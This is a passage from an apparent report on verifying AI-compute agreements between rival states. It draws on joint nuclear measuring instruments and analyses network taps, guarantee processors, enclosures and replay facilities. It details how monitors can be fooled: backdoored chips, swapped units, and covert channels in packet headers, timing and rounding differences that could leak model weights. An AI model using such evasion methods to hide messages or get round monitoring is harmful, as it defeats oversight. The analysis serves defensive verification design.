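The formula with $d$ can also make a sample look better than it is. Suppose $d$ is 50 per cent and the examiner's chance of spotting the change is independent for each altered device. Sampling one device in a thousand would then give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 6,000 altered devices.

But altered devices from one source probably all contain the same change. If the examiner's method can't see it on the first chip, it won't see it on the next one either. Suppose that the 50 per cent is the chance that the method can see this kind of change at all. The overall chance of discovery is then

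$$0.5\times\left(1-0.999^{6000}\right)\approx 50\%,$$

and no number of further samples will raise it above that. The results for look-alike cells suggest that this is the more realistic case for a clever attacker, since two cells with identical via patterns look the same on every copy of the chip. Dust and blurred pictures, by contrast, vary from chip to chip, so more samples do help against them.

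The states should therefore examine their samples with several methods instead of spending the whole budget on one. They could photograph most of the chips from the back, delayer a smaller number completely to check the wiring, and use dopant-sensitive imaging on a few, concentrating on the parts that hold keys or generate random numbers. They should also choose the chips for each method at random, so that an attacker can't tell which ones will be examined most closely. Imaging the main chip doesn't check other components, so if a tap has separate port chips, the states need to sample those as well.

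### Drawing the sample

All these calculations assume that nobody can predict or steer the selection. If the host chose the devices for testing, it could hand over clean ones and keep the altered ones. If the inspector chose them, it could avoid any in which its own state had planted a backdoor. Both sides therefore need control over the draw, as in nuclear inspections that rely on random choice.

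The exchange of hashed random numbers described earlier gives them that control, but the states should list the serial number of every finished device and seal the whole batch before they reveal their numbers and calculate which devices to test. Otherwise, somebody who knew the result of the draw could put altered chips in the devices that would not be tested. A device missing from the list can never be drawn, so data centres should accept only listed devices.

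In this exchange, the state that reveals its number second knows the result before revealing it. If it dislikes the selection, it could claim a technical fault and ask for a new draw. The agreement could remove this incentive by rejecting the whole batch whenever a state fails to reveal its number.

The sampled devices have to reach the laboratory without anyone swapping them, so both states need to guard them on the way and check the seals on arrival. The examination destroys the chip, so a state that doubts the result can't examine the same chip again. The two states could watch each other's technicians and share the original pictures, and each could use its own software to compare them with the frozen layout.

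If neither state trusts the other's laboratory even then, they can divide the samples at random and each examine half. But each state would then have only half as many results it trusts. If they sampled one device in a thousand overall, each state's laboratory would have a 39 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered devices, down from 63 per cent. The states would have to destroy twice as many devices to restore the 63 per cent chance.

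The states also have to decide when to draw the sample. Samples taken at the factory can't reveal a device that somebody substituted during shipping or installation. The states could draw some of the sample later from working data centres and replace the removed devices with spares. The host would want the keys and any stored data erased before a device left its building, and the inspector would want to make sure that the erasure didn't remove evidence of a hidden function. Erasing a chip's memory wouldn't hide a change to the circuit itself, because it leaves the transistors and wiring as they were.

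## Nuclear measuring equipment developed by more than one state

Nuclear laboratories faced this kind of distrust decades before anyone proposed verification devices for data centres, and they had only a few instruments to sample from. Several states, including Russia and the United States, have jointly developed nuclear measuring instruments. The devices worked on real plutonium, but all remained prototypes.

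Each of these systems checks whether a closed container holds what the host declares. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) distinguishes two ways of doing this. An attribute system checks for agreed properties, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium. A template system compares the container's radiation with a recording from an item that both sides accept as genuine, such as a warhead that inspectors watched technicians remove from a randomly chosen missile. The recording is secret, so the parties also need a safe way to store it.

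The host will most likely supply the equipment for sensitive items, according to Kouzes and Fuller (2001) in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*. One reason, according to Luke (2010) in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, is that a nuclear site's own safety and security rules apply whatever a treaty says. Relying on the host's equipment puts the inspector in a weak position. Alexander Glaser told Princeton Engineering (2019) that someone who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

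### An American weapon component measured before Russian officials

Bukharin explains in *Russian and US technology development* that by the late 1990s it was clear that Russia and the United States were not prepared to exchange classified technical information. This made information barriers more important. On 16 August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory measured the plutonium core, or pit, of a nuclear weapon in front of a Russian delegation. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* reports that the scientists confirmed the pit's declared characteristics without releasing classified information.

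The Americans had built the system themselves. It combined two kinds of detector. A germanium detector separates gamma rays of nearly equal energy, which gives the ratio $r$ of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Weapons plutonium contains little plutonium-240. The second detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so the rate of near-simultaneous arrivals indicates the mass of plutonium-240, $m_{240}$. Ignoring other isotopes, the total mass is then

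$$M \approx m_{240}\left(1+\frac{1}{r}\right).$$

For example, 120 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.06 give a total plutonium mass of about 2.1 kilograms. The instrument must calculate these secret numbers to decide which lamp to light, so they exist inside the casing even though the inspector is not allowed to see them.

The American system checked six attributes. The two later devices, which states designed together, checked fewer.

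| Attribute | American system | Russian-built AVNG | UK–Norway device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons-grade isotopes | Ratio of 240 to 239 below 0.1 | Ratio of 240 to 239 below 0.1 | Ratio of 239 to 240 above an agreed level |
| Mass | At least 500 g | More than 2 kg | Not checked |
| Age | Older than January 1997 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Absence of oxide | Yes | Not checked | Not checked |
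| Symmetry | Neutron readings within 15% of their mean | Not checked | Not checked |

The thresholds reveal very little. The United States had already declassified the fact that all its plutonium pits contain at least 500 grams, so the Russians learned nothing new about the pit from a green light for mass. But a low threshold makes cheating easier, because a host could pass the mass test with 600 grams of weapons plutonium and keep the rest of the pit.

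The Americans began the demonstration by measuring two unclassified samples in an open mode, which displays detailed results. One sample was a lopsided arrangement of fuel-grade plutonium plates, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then switched to a secure mode, which shows results only on the lamps, and measured the pit. The Russians were asked to choose one of the two earlier samples to be measured again in secure mode, and they picked the oxide. Finally, the Americans showed that the system shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier, switched it off, and invited the visitors to look at the equipment up close.

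The repeat measurement checked for a device rigged to work correctly in open mode but light only green lamps in secure mode, since a properly working device should fail the oxide sample on the oxide test. The measurement could not rule out a hidden function with a different trigger, such as a small extra radiation source in the container.

The Americans wanted only to convince the Russians that an inspector could fully authenticate such a system, not to have the Russians authenticate it themselves. The Russian visitors watched the host's device work for a day and had no copy to take apart at home.

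### The Trilateral Initiative and the Russian-built AVNG

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, also joined both countries in launching the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to develop a verification system for weapons material that either country had released from its defence programmes (IAEA, 2000). IAEA inspectors come from many countries, including ones without nuclear weapons, so a leak to them would have spread secrets further than a leak between two nuclear powers.

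Their experts met for about four years before provisionally agreeing on technical requirements for an attribute system, which became AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays). According to *AVNG*, an annotated bibliography from Los Alamos, all three parties took part in the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and VNIIEF, the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, built and demonstrated it. The initiative ended in 2002, but the American and Russian laboratories continued the work.

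The AVNG used red or green lights to show whether plutonium was present, whether its mass was above two kilograms, and whether its isotopic ratio was below 0.1, according to *Testing the AVNG*. *AVNG System Demonstration* reports that in June 2009, thirteen years after the launch of the Trilateral Initiative, a joint American and Russian audience in Sarov watched the system measure several multi-kilogram plutonium sources in both open and secure modes.

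Luke, who worked at the American weapons laboratory Livermore, says that in the early stages the two teams met twice a year, held monthly conference calls and exchanged emails freely, discussing everything from statistics to engineering details. He thinks that they should have communicated even more, and that the project took too long. High staff turnover caused some of the delay, as did budgets and policymakers, which the engineers could not control.

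The host put protecting its secrets ahead of keeping to its declaration, while the inspector cared most about the declaration. The narrow scope of the problem helped. The parties had agreed on three attributes to measure and assumed that all three needed an information barrier, so the Russians did not have to analyse which secrets the measurements might reveal. Luke adds that without this assumption the Americans could not have taken part in the discussions about the attributes at all. He also finds it unclear how the design would have proceeded if the parties had not agreed on what to measure.

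Russia built an information barrier with several layers, similar to those the United States had built in the 1990s, although the Russian engineers relied more on software. Luke attributes the similarity to both countries having the same secrets to protect, rather than to cooperation. If so, two rivals may find it easier than expected to agree on what a barrier must do, though they may still disagree about whether to trust software or circuits to do it.

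The inspector's main check was to measure known plutonium standards jointly. The parties also planned to measure items in random order, so that a host could not simply time a hidden switch. Luke concedes that joint measurements are not an ideal form of authentication, though they give the inspector some confidence. His conclusion that adversaries can design a measuring system together, with a great deal of work, is well supported because the device exists. But that conclusion only covers building such a system, and neither side had to decide whether a treaty should depend on its lights.

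### The information barrier designed by Britain and Norway

Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, so their collaboration faced a legal limit that the American and Russian teams did not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help non-nuclear states acquire weapons and forbids non-nuclear states to seek such help. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) states that the two teams never discussed or used information that could aid proliferation. The work began in 2007 and involved Norwegian research institutes and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment.

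The teams first built a device that recognised cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material. A second version measured plutonium to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed level. It was light, fairly cheap and battery-powered. Kütt and Glaser add that an ordinary 8-bit microcontroller processed the data and that the teams published the software and circuit diagrams.

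The engineers wrote the software in two languages to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. The Ada version is fairly easy for people to read but needs a compiler. In the assembly version, each line corresponds closely to a machine instruction, which removes most of the concern that a compiler could secretly alter the program but makes the code's purpose harder to follow. The 2015 paper reaches no conclusion about which version is easier to authenticate.

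In autumn 2012 the teams tested the device at a nuclear site in Dounreay, Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom (the European nuclear safeguards body) present. The plutonium samples weighed hundreds of grams and had various isotopic ratios. The teams then improved the device's accuracy, and in 2014 they tested it on internationally recognised standards. These tests let them estimate how often it would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory, but it was harder to know what a green light would mean for an unknown object in another party's facility.

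In an earlier exercise, in December 2010, British staff at the Atomic Weapons Establishment played the hosts from a fictitious nuclear state and Norwegians played the inspectors, reversing their roles from exercises in Norway in 2008 and 2009. The inspectors had to plan how to use a radiation detector with an information barrier, but the hosts would not give them building plans or explain how the weapon container was made. Fire and explosives rules also restricted what the inspectors could do and how long they could stay. Without knowing more about the room and the container, they could not tell whether the hosts might falsify the detector's readings from outside, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

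Joint design doesn't solve this problem, because even a perfect instrument can measure the wrong object. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that whether verification is possible depends on the treaty's purpose and the access it grants. They still recommend joint design, starting with a thorough specification that covers data, analysis, hardware, software and the device's whole working life. But they describe their own device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

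### One unit to use and another to examine

The host and the inspector each want to be the last to handle a device alone, but only one of them can be. The host wants to check that the device is safe just before it measures a warhead, and the inspector wants to check it just before relying on the result. If the inspector takes the device home for examination, the host won't want it back, because the inspector may have added a transmitter. If the host keeps it overnight, the inspector can no longer be sure what is inside.

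The usual answer is to make several identical units. After joint design, the procedure has four steps.

1. The builder makes, say, ten copies.
2. The host examines and certifies them all.
3. With both sides watching, the inspector randomly picks one copy for the measurement and another for examination.
4. The inspector's laboratory takes the second copy apart.

The host knows that the inspector has never been alone with the unit that measures the warhead. The other unit can leave the country because it has never measured anything secret. The inspector's engineers can examine it in their own laboratory, where they can trace signals and try tools that a short joint inspection doesn't allow. They can also rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the installed version.

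Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful authentication tool. If a host altered all ten copies of the equipment, the laboratory would be certain to receive an altered one. The host's best choice would be to alter five, which would give it only a 28 per cent chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and takes a clean one home, and a 50 per cent risk that the laboratory receives an altered copy.

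Sampling works only if the laboratory can recognise an alteration. The laboratory may need months to examine its copy, but the measurement takes place within hours or days. The parties therefore need to agree on what happens to a warhead that passed if the laboratory later finds a hidden function in its copy.

Kouzes and Fuller mention that somebody could swap the software in a unit that stays with the host between visits. The inspectors can seal the unit and point a camera at it, so that a host would have to defeat both protections at once. If they are not satisfied that the unit remained protected, they have to authenticate it again. On each visit they can also replace a randomly chosen module and take another home, but the spare modules are usually in the host's building too and need the same protection. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) would also require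 inspectors to authenticate the unit again after every repair or upgrade.

The inspector would most like to examine the unit that has just measured the warhead, but the host can't easily allow this because the unit's memory may hold traces of the measurement. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *‘SAFE’ technology protects data from theft and accidental distribution* (2024) describes a device that erases memory when someone tampers with it, which its developers hope will improve information barriers. A reliable eraser might persuade a host to release used equipment, but it could also remove a hidden function that existed only in the memory.

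### A detector built around a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics so simple and so old that hidden functions would be implausible. They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor found in early home computers and arcade machines. It has 4,237 transistors, while Nvidia's Blackwell has about 50 million times as many.

There were two reasons for choosing an old chip, the 6502. It has so little processing power that an elaborate hidden function would be hard to fit in. More importantly, its designers are unlikely to have planted a backdoor for warhead inspections, because they could not have known that somebody would use the chip for that purpose, with software and circuits that did not yet exist.

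The chip is also unusually well understood. Enthusiasts have photographed it, worked out the complete circuit, and built a working replica from individual transistors. The original design files are unavailable, so an examiner would have to compare a chip with this reconstructed circuit. The processor is small enough for people to follow the whole circuit and look for parts with no apparent purpose.

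The prototype, IBX II, is an Apple IIe computer with two added circuit cards. One supplies high voltage to a standard sodium-iodide radiation detector. The other converts the electrical pulse from each gamma ray into a number from 0 to 255, depending on the gamma ray's energy. The computer's 6502 processor counts how often each number occurs. It stops after 262,144 gamma rays, which takes a little over two minutes at 2,000 per second. For calibration, the detector measures thorium in welding rods wrapped around it, because thorium produces a gamma ray of known energy.

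The program then groups the counts into 12 broad energy bins and compares them with a template. If $M_i$ is the number of counts in bin $i$ and $T_i$ the number in the template, it calculates

$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{(M_i-T_i)^2}{T_i}.$$

A large value means a poor match. If a bin contains 40,000 counts in the template, random variation of about 200 counts adds 1 to the sum, while a difference of 5 per cent, or 2,000 counts, adds 100. Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set the pass/fail threshold at 100.

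To test it, they used weak laboratory sources in place of a warhead. Cobalt-60 represented the genuine item, and the same cobalt-60 with a little caesium-137 added represented the false one. They measured each 150 times, and the results fell into two clearly separate groups. The spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern detector. The program takes up only about 4,000 bytes, short enough for both sides to check every instruction.

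The experiment shows that a very old processor can do the calculation. Nobody tested a good imitation warhead, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the instrument could tell one from a real warhead. Genuine warheads of the same type also vary in age and manufacture, so the parties would have to choose a threshold that tolerates these differences, and a more tolerant threshold would make cheating easier. The secret template is also still a problem. Kütt and Glaser were considering storing it on punched cards, which people can inspect more easily than electronic memory.

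The argument from age applies to only part of the instrument. Kütt and Glaser designed the two cards and used bought-in parts, including a compact high-voltage supply and the chip that turns pulses into numbers. They say simpler parts could replace the supply. An inspector would also need proof that each 6502 is genuine, because manufacturers still produce the design and somebody could put a new chip inside an old-looking package. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into X-ray microscopy and ways to confirm a chip's age, but both would bring back some of the examination that the old processor was meant to make easier.

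### Equipment used under agreements in force

States have used radiation detectors under arms control treaties, but to answer simpler questions. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish a permitted Soviet missile from a banned one with more warheads. Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors could use such detectors to check a host's declaration that an object was non-nuclear. These instruments did not need to hide secret measurements from the inspectors, because the parties to the 1987 treaty had agreed to disclose the neutron counts and the objects measured under New START contained no warhead.

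A longer-lasting example is the 1993 agreement under which the United States bought reactor fuel that Russia had made by diluting highly enriched uranium from its weapons. The agreement lasted until 2013 and let the United States monitor the dilution. American laboratories supplied meters that continuously measured the flow and enrichment of the uranium in the pipes of the Russian plants. These meters are closer to a network tap than any warhead detector is, since the host had foreign equipment in a working plant for years. But Russia was paid for every delivery, and the uranium in the pipes no longer had the shape or composition of a weapon component.

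Kütt and Glaser say that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable information barrier. By their standard, the host must accept the device's use to measure classified items, and the inspector must have high confidence in the result. In their 2000 demonstration, the Americans met the first condition by measuring a real pit. Kütt and Glaser argue that no device has met both conditions, and that distrust of the electronics has kept warhead measurements out of arms control.

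That is probably only part of the explanation. No treaty in force has required states to confirm warheads in this way, so governments had little reason to finish the equipment, make dozens of copies or settle the remaining disputes. The record therefore doesn't show whether two states would complete this work if an agreement depended on it.

### What carries over to data centres

The nuclear projects are good precedents for designing a device together, but none of the teams tried to manufacture chips together or jointly supervise a chip factory. The laboratories jointly chose and checked circuits, software and procedures, and bought the chips. The American system ran on Intel processors, and the British and Norwegian device used commercial components. Even the Russian-built AVNG contained a commercial spectrometer from an American company.

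The vintage processor is suitable only for slow devices. A 6502 runs at about one million cycles per second. Even if it could hash one byte every 100 cycles, which is generous, a 100-gigabyte-per-second network tap would need ten million of them. A power meter that takes one reading per second is a better candidate.

Choosing chips that predate their use in verification is also less reassuring for a network tap. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, dates the start of AI verification research to 2020, so a network chip from 2015 would be older than the field. But intelligence services were already interested in network equipment in 2015, while nobody had a comparable reason to tamper with a chip for arcade games. Someone might have planted a backdoor in the network chip for ordinary spying that also works against a tap.

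Data centre devices also release more information. If AVNG checked 1,000 containers, its three lights could disclose at most 3,000 bits in total. A tap that sent one 256-bit hash per second would exceed that in 12 seconds. However, hidden messages are easier to rule out in hashes than in radiation measurements. Radiation counts vary from one measurement to the next, so nobody can predict a detector's exact readings. A hash of known data has only one correct value, so a host that recomputes every hash can check that no message is hidden in it.

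Honest results can reveal secrets too. An article in War on the Rocks warns that a series of summary statements about chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that gaps in chip availability could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images and data on hiring and power consumption, or store them until it has better tools for analysing them. The article says the host should be able to verify what the inspector collected, kept and disclosed, and that AI monitoring has not been proven able to achieve this against a state. The risk of such leaks is smaller with a warhead detector because inspectors use it on a limited number of objects, at times that both sides know.

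Choosing between identical units carries over well to taps, because a fleet of thousands makes it cheap to set some aside for examination, whereas a nuclear project may have only a few expensive copies. Protecting the units after selection is harder. Inspectors can bring a newly selected detector to a warhead and stay with it during the measurement, but a tap or guarantee processor would have to remain in the host's building for years, mostly unattended. The problem of leaving a unit with the host would therefore be routine, and the parties would depend much more on the enclosure, the cameras and regular replacement of randomly chosen units.

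There is also disagreement about when to begin. Luke argues that engineers cannot develop information barriers independently of a particular agreement, because the design depends on what that agreement measures and which secrets it puts at risk. Norway and the United Kingdom similarly found that equipment designed without a specific treaty in mind may be unusable. Kütt and Glaser, however, want devices to be ready when the next political opportunity arises. The case for an early start is stronger for AI, because a collaboration as long as AVNG would outlast several generations of AI chips. If negotiators ordered equipment only after signing, the machines it was designed for might be out of use by the time it arrived.

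Amodo, a hardware company, wrote in the second half of 2026 that it was building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also described a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification devices, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. This is Amodo's own account of work in progress, and it does not describe two rival governments designing or examining the equipment. Amodo also asks companies and governments which claims about AI development they most want to check, whereas AVNG's designers knew which claims their equipment had to check before they began.

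Rival states could follow the British and Norwegian example without waiting for a treaty. Those teams began with cobalt instead of plutonium and swapped the roles of host and inspector. Two governments could likewise swap roles and practise on a published AI model in a small mock data centre, where no secret model weights would be at risk. Each could look for hidden functions planted by the other. They could then record how often the examiners were fooled, which the nuclear projects mostly did not do.

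## Designs that need less mutual trust

The Russian-built AVNG reached a joint demonstration thirteen years after the launch of the Trilateral Initiative. States that can't wait that long, or whose engineers can't work together so closely, could look for a design in which each side relies on its own equipment. All the proposals still require some mutual trust, but in some of them both sides have to trust a piece of glass or a guarded room, which is easier to inspect than a processor.

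### Two processors that must agree

Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that struggle to collaborate could each design and manufacture a guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device could lock if their outputs differed. A country outside both blocs could trust the device too, as long as it didn't expect the blocs to collude. Aarne and Petrie think an increase in overhead from, say, 5 to 10 per cent would be bearable. Cankaya notes that aviation, railways and spaceflight already compare redundant computers in this way, though mostly to catch faults rather than sabotage.

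Duplicating the processor makes outputs harder to forge, but it also makes the device easier to stop and its secrets easier to leak. Suppose an attacker from outside both blocs has a probability of 0.1 of compromising each processor, independently of the other. The attacker must compromise both to forge an output, so the risk of forgery falls from 0.1 to $0.1^2=0.01$. But a single compromised processor can stop the device by causing a mismatch, or leak what it sees, so each of these risks rises from 0.1 to $1-0.9^2=0.19$.

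A third processor, from a third bloc, changes the balance.

| Arrangement | Forged output | Forced stop | At least one processor compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two that must match | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Three, of which any two decide | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.271 |
| Three that must all match | 0.001 | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Letting any two of three processors decide is a compromise, but it requires a third bloc that neither rival suspects of siding with the other. It also gives one more processor access to the host's secrets.

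These figures overstate the scheme's security, because the most likely attacker is one of the two blocs, which doesn't have to break into the processor it built. If the host's bloc has a 0.1 chance of compromising the inspector's processor, its chance of forging an output is also 0.1. The pair is therefore no safer for the inspector than the inspector's own processor alone. Adding the host bloc's processor does protect the host, because the inspector's processor can't then send out a false accusation or a stolen secret without causing a mismatch.

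But the host's processor can't prevent a deliberate mismatch. The inspector's bloc could build a hidden trigger into its own processor that makes it give a wrong answer, which would lock the host's AI chips. Duplication leaves the host exposed to the same sabotage that made it distrust a foreign guarantee processor. Baker and colleagues point out that cutting monitoring devices off from the internet makes it harder to send a message to many of them at once. The device could also report a mismatch before locking, but a cheating host could keep computing in the meantime.

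A mismatch can also carry information, since anyone who sees the device stop learns at least one bit. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree to investigate if faults exceed a set rate. A few bits a year aren't enough to transmit a model, but they could reveal the answers to some well-chosen yes-or-no questions about it.

The processors must also fail independently, which is difficult when both follow one specification. A weakness in the specification, like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, would be in both. A 2 per cent chance of a shared flaw that allows forgery would raise the outside attacker's overall chance of success from 1 per cent to about 3. Cankaya recommends separately sourced components and little common code for redundant computers in general. Some overlap is unavoidable because the outputs have to match exactly.

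### Why both sides must trust the comparing part

A component has to compare the two outputs and act on the result. If an attacker replaces it with one that always reports a match, the uncompromised processor no longer protects anybody. Aarne and Petrie accept that this component needs an enclosure that both blocs trust. They suggest nesting two enclosures, one from each bloc, so that neither bloc could reach the component by opening only its own. If the AI chip is inside as well, its heat has to escape through both walls, and both blocs have to be present for every repair.

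A comparison circuit is much easier to trust than a processor. Checking whether two 256-bit hashes are equal takes about 500 logic gates, or a few thousand transistors, which is few enough that engineers could trace the whole circuit by eye. The 1970s processor that Kütt and Glaser used has about as many transistors.

When the device only outputs a signed statement, it may not need a part that compares the two processors' outputs. Each processor can sign with its own key, and the recipient can require both signatures. The enclosure must still ensure that both processors see the AI chip's real traffic. A lock on the AI chip is harder to build this way, because some circuit inside the device has to decide whether the chip runs.

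### Enclosures built by the other side

Aarne and Petrie also propose using the rivalry between two blocs by having each design and make the enclosures for the other's AI chips. Each bloc would then have a strong incentive to build an enclosure that the other could not get around. If one bloc knows of a finer drill than the other does, it could also use a tighter mesh without having to explain why.

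The host would worry about a backdoor in the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie think the host could remove much of this risk by keeping the builder away from the enclosed chips, since a weak spot is of little use to a builder who can't reach it. This argument is most convincing for an enclosure that only reveals tampering. One that wipes keys or blows fuses could contain a hidden timer that triggers this response without the builder needing access after delivery. The host could take some enclosures apart to look for a timer, but it would also learn how to attack the rest. The builder therefore has to design for an attacker who has studied the enclosure closely.

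Aarne and Petrie don't expect the same approach to work for guarantee processors, because the licensing might contain a planted flaw, as described earlier. The builder might be able to exploit such a flaw without entering the building. If the host blocked all outside messages, its processors would receive no new licences and the chips would stop anyway.

### Buying ordinary parts at random

A saboteur who can't predict which parts the states will use has to alter many of them. Suppose the states buy 100 processors at random from shops in several countries, and the model sells a million units. The saboteur would have to alter about 6,900 of the million to have an even chance of getting at least one altered processor into the 100. If the states placed a custom order instead, altering one processor would be enough. Altering thousands also gives unrelated customers more chances to notice the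 tampering.

Neither state should buy the parts alone, because it could swap them on the way back. The two states could use jointly generated random numbers to choose the shops and units, each send a buyer, and buy twice as many parts as they need. They could then dismantle a random half.

Random purchase protects against changes to individual units, such as a swap in transit. It doesn't help if the maker builds a backdoor into the whole product line, since one altered mask or firmware release reaches every buyer at little extra cost. The altered constant in Juniper's firewalls spread this way. *HOACS* (2024), a paper on protecting off-the-shelf processors from hardware Trojans, assumes that buyers of these processors can trust nobody in the supply chain, whereas a buyer who designs a custom chip can at least trust the design.

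Even if a whole product line had a backdoor, the backdoor would have to work in a device that its author didn't foresee. This is the argument for using vintage electronics, and it also applies to modern field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), because engineers load the circuit after the chip is made. Cankaya and colleagues favour FPGAs for network taps partly for this reason, but they acknowledge that some features are predictable, such as the fixed positions of the input and output connections. A backdoor at a network port might therefore recognise a special packet whatever the rest of the chip does. American companies also dominate the market for large FPGAs, so buying from randomly chosen shops would not reassure China about the manufacturer.

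The protection also weakens over time, because once the states publish a design that names a part, its maker knows where later units may go. The states would have to buy enough spares before announcing their choice, or switch to different parts every few years.

### How the Secure Gateway Device works

Cankaya and colleagues designed their network tap, the Secure Gateway Device, so that no processor in it has to be trusted by both sides. It copies the signal with passive optical splitters, the simplest of which is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light in one passes into the other. A splitter has no transistors or software, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. Each side reads its copy of the signal with its own equipment. As Cankaya explains in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, chips that the two sides do not jointly trust can check each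 other in this way.

The device sits at the data centre's boundary, in one version just inside the point where the host removes the encryption used on the internet. Outgoing traffic goes through these steps:

1. The two sides generate random numbers with the exchange described earlier for design constants, each using its own device. They prepare the numbers in bulk and use them in a fixed order, so no packet has to wait.

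2. A component called an active warden cleans the packet headers, which contain addresses and other delivery information. The sender can choose some of this information freely and use it to hide messages. For example, a client that picks port 5000 or 5001 conveys one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections per second. The warden overwrites such fields with zeros where it can. Some fields must be unpredictable to prevent outsiders from hijacking the connection, and there it uses the joint random numbers. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies reach the right place.

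3. The warden holds the packets briefly, for instance for 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule. This removes most of the information that a sender could hide in the gaps. The warden also emits fresh light, which removes anything hidden in the original light's colour or polarisation.

4. Through splitters, both sides watch what the warden sends. They know the random numbers, so they can check that it used the right ones.

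5. A processor that the inspector trusts hashes the contents of the packets and sends the hashes out on a separate fibre. A splitter gives the host a copy, and the host recomputes the hashes from its own records. If the processor had added even one bit, the host would see it.

6. The hashes pass through another timing device, which the host controls, so that the inspector's processor can't signal through the moments at which it sends them. The inspector uses a further splitter to check that the host's device hasn't changed the hashes.

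7. Later come the random challenges described earlier, of which 3,200 have a 96 per cent chance of detecting a host that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. For each challenged hash, the host sends the prompts and answers behind it to the closed facility, which repeats the computation.

A hash hides only data that is hard to guess. Chatbots often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each hash covered a single token and otherwise predictable data, the inspector could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could recover sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month, assuming 1,000 plausible tokens at each position. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 packets together.

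### What can still get past the gateway

The Secure Gateway Device is still only a specification. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They acknowledge that it still needs to be tested in hardware and attacked by specialists. Other researchers have built a fast warden from a programmable network switch, but their design assumes that one party trusts the whole device. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet built a warden directly into the circuitry of a field-programmable gate array, which a treaty would probably require.

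Much the largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. Repeating a computation on AI chips doesn't always give exactly the same result, because rounding depends on the order of the operations. If the replay facility tolerates small differences, a cheating host can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 AI chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to

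$$200{,}000\times 2{,}000\times 0.1=40\text{ million bits per second},$$

which is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is a worst case, with every chip working at full speed and the host controlling every answer. The host could close most of the gap by making its computations repeatable and recording details such as how many requests each chip processed together. Faked hardware failures would carry much less, about 1,000 bits a day.

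The gateway is meant to stop the results of forbidden computations from leaving through the tapped cables. It doesn't prevent the computations themselves or limit hidden instructions coming in. A host could secretly run a long computation whose useful result is only a few bits, or have a technician carry the results out on a disk.

Physical monitoring is therefore essential. In Cankaya's working draft, guards and sensors continuously monitor who enters the data centre, what they touch, the tap's cabling, the outer perimeter, and any radio or sound signals from the servers. Both sides also inspect random samples of the optical parts. The draft does not specify how the devices should raise an alarm when they disagree without letting the host block it or the inspector use it to send out secrets.

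The gateway creates a smaller availability problem than a guarantee processor does. All traffic passes through the warden, so anyone who can make it fail can cut the data centre off. But the AI chips inside would keep working, and the host could restore the connection by replacing the warden under supervision.

### The room where computers repeat the work

The replay facility handles the host's prompts, answers and model weights, so it raises the problem of distrust that the gateway avoids. Cankaya would install at least three sets of computers there, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Splitters would send every set the same inputs, and a result would leave the room only if all the sets produced it. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, this makes forgery very unlikely but forced stops common. A stop does less harm here because it delays an inspection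 but leaves the data centre running.

If the inspector has to repeat the work on the host's own type of AI chip, Cankaya suggests putting that chip under the control of a small computer that the inspector trusts. The small computer gives the chip the inputs but not the host's claimed answer, so the chip can't copy it, and then compares the chip's result with the claim. But if this chip and the host's original chips contain the same hidden function, they might produce the same false answer from the same input, so the inspector would still want occasional checks on different hardware.

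The room might need only three racks, so the parties could guard it much more strictly than a whole data centre. They would need this stricter security because computers under the inspector's control would be working directly on the host's secrets.

Training is harder to replay than answers to customers. A check on training might occupy the entire data centre while it repeats all the work since the last saved copy of the model, according to *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay that retells Cankaya's scheme under the name "Glass Perimeter". Some newer training methods divide the work among groups of computers that exchange data only occasionally, and the essay speculates that inspectors could then replay one group's work at a time.

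### A warhead test that doesn't record the secret

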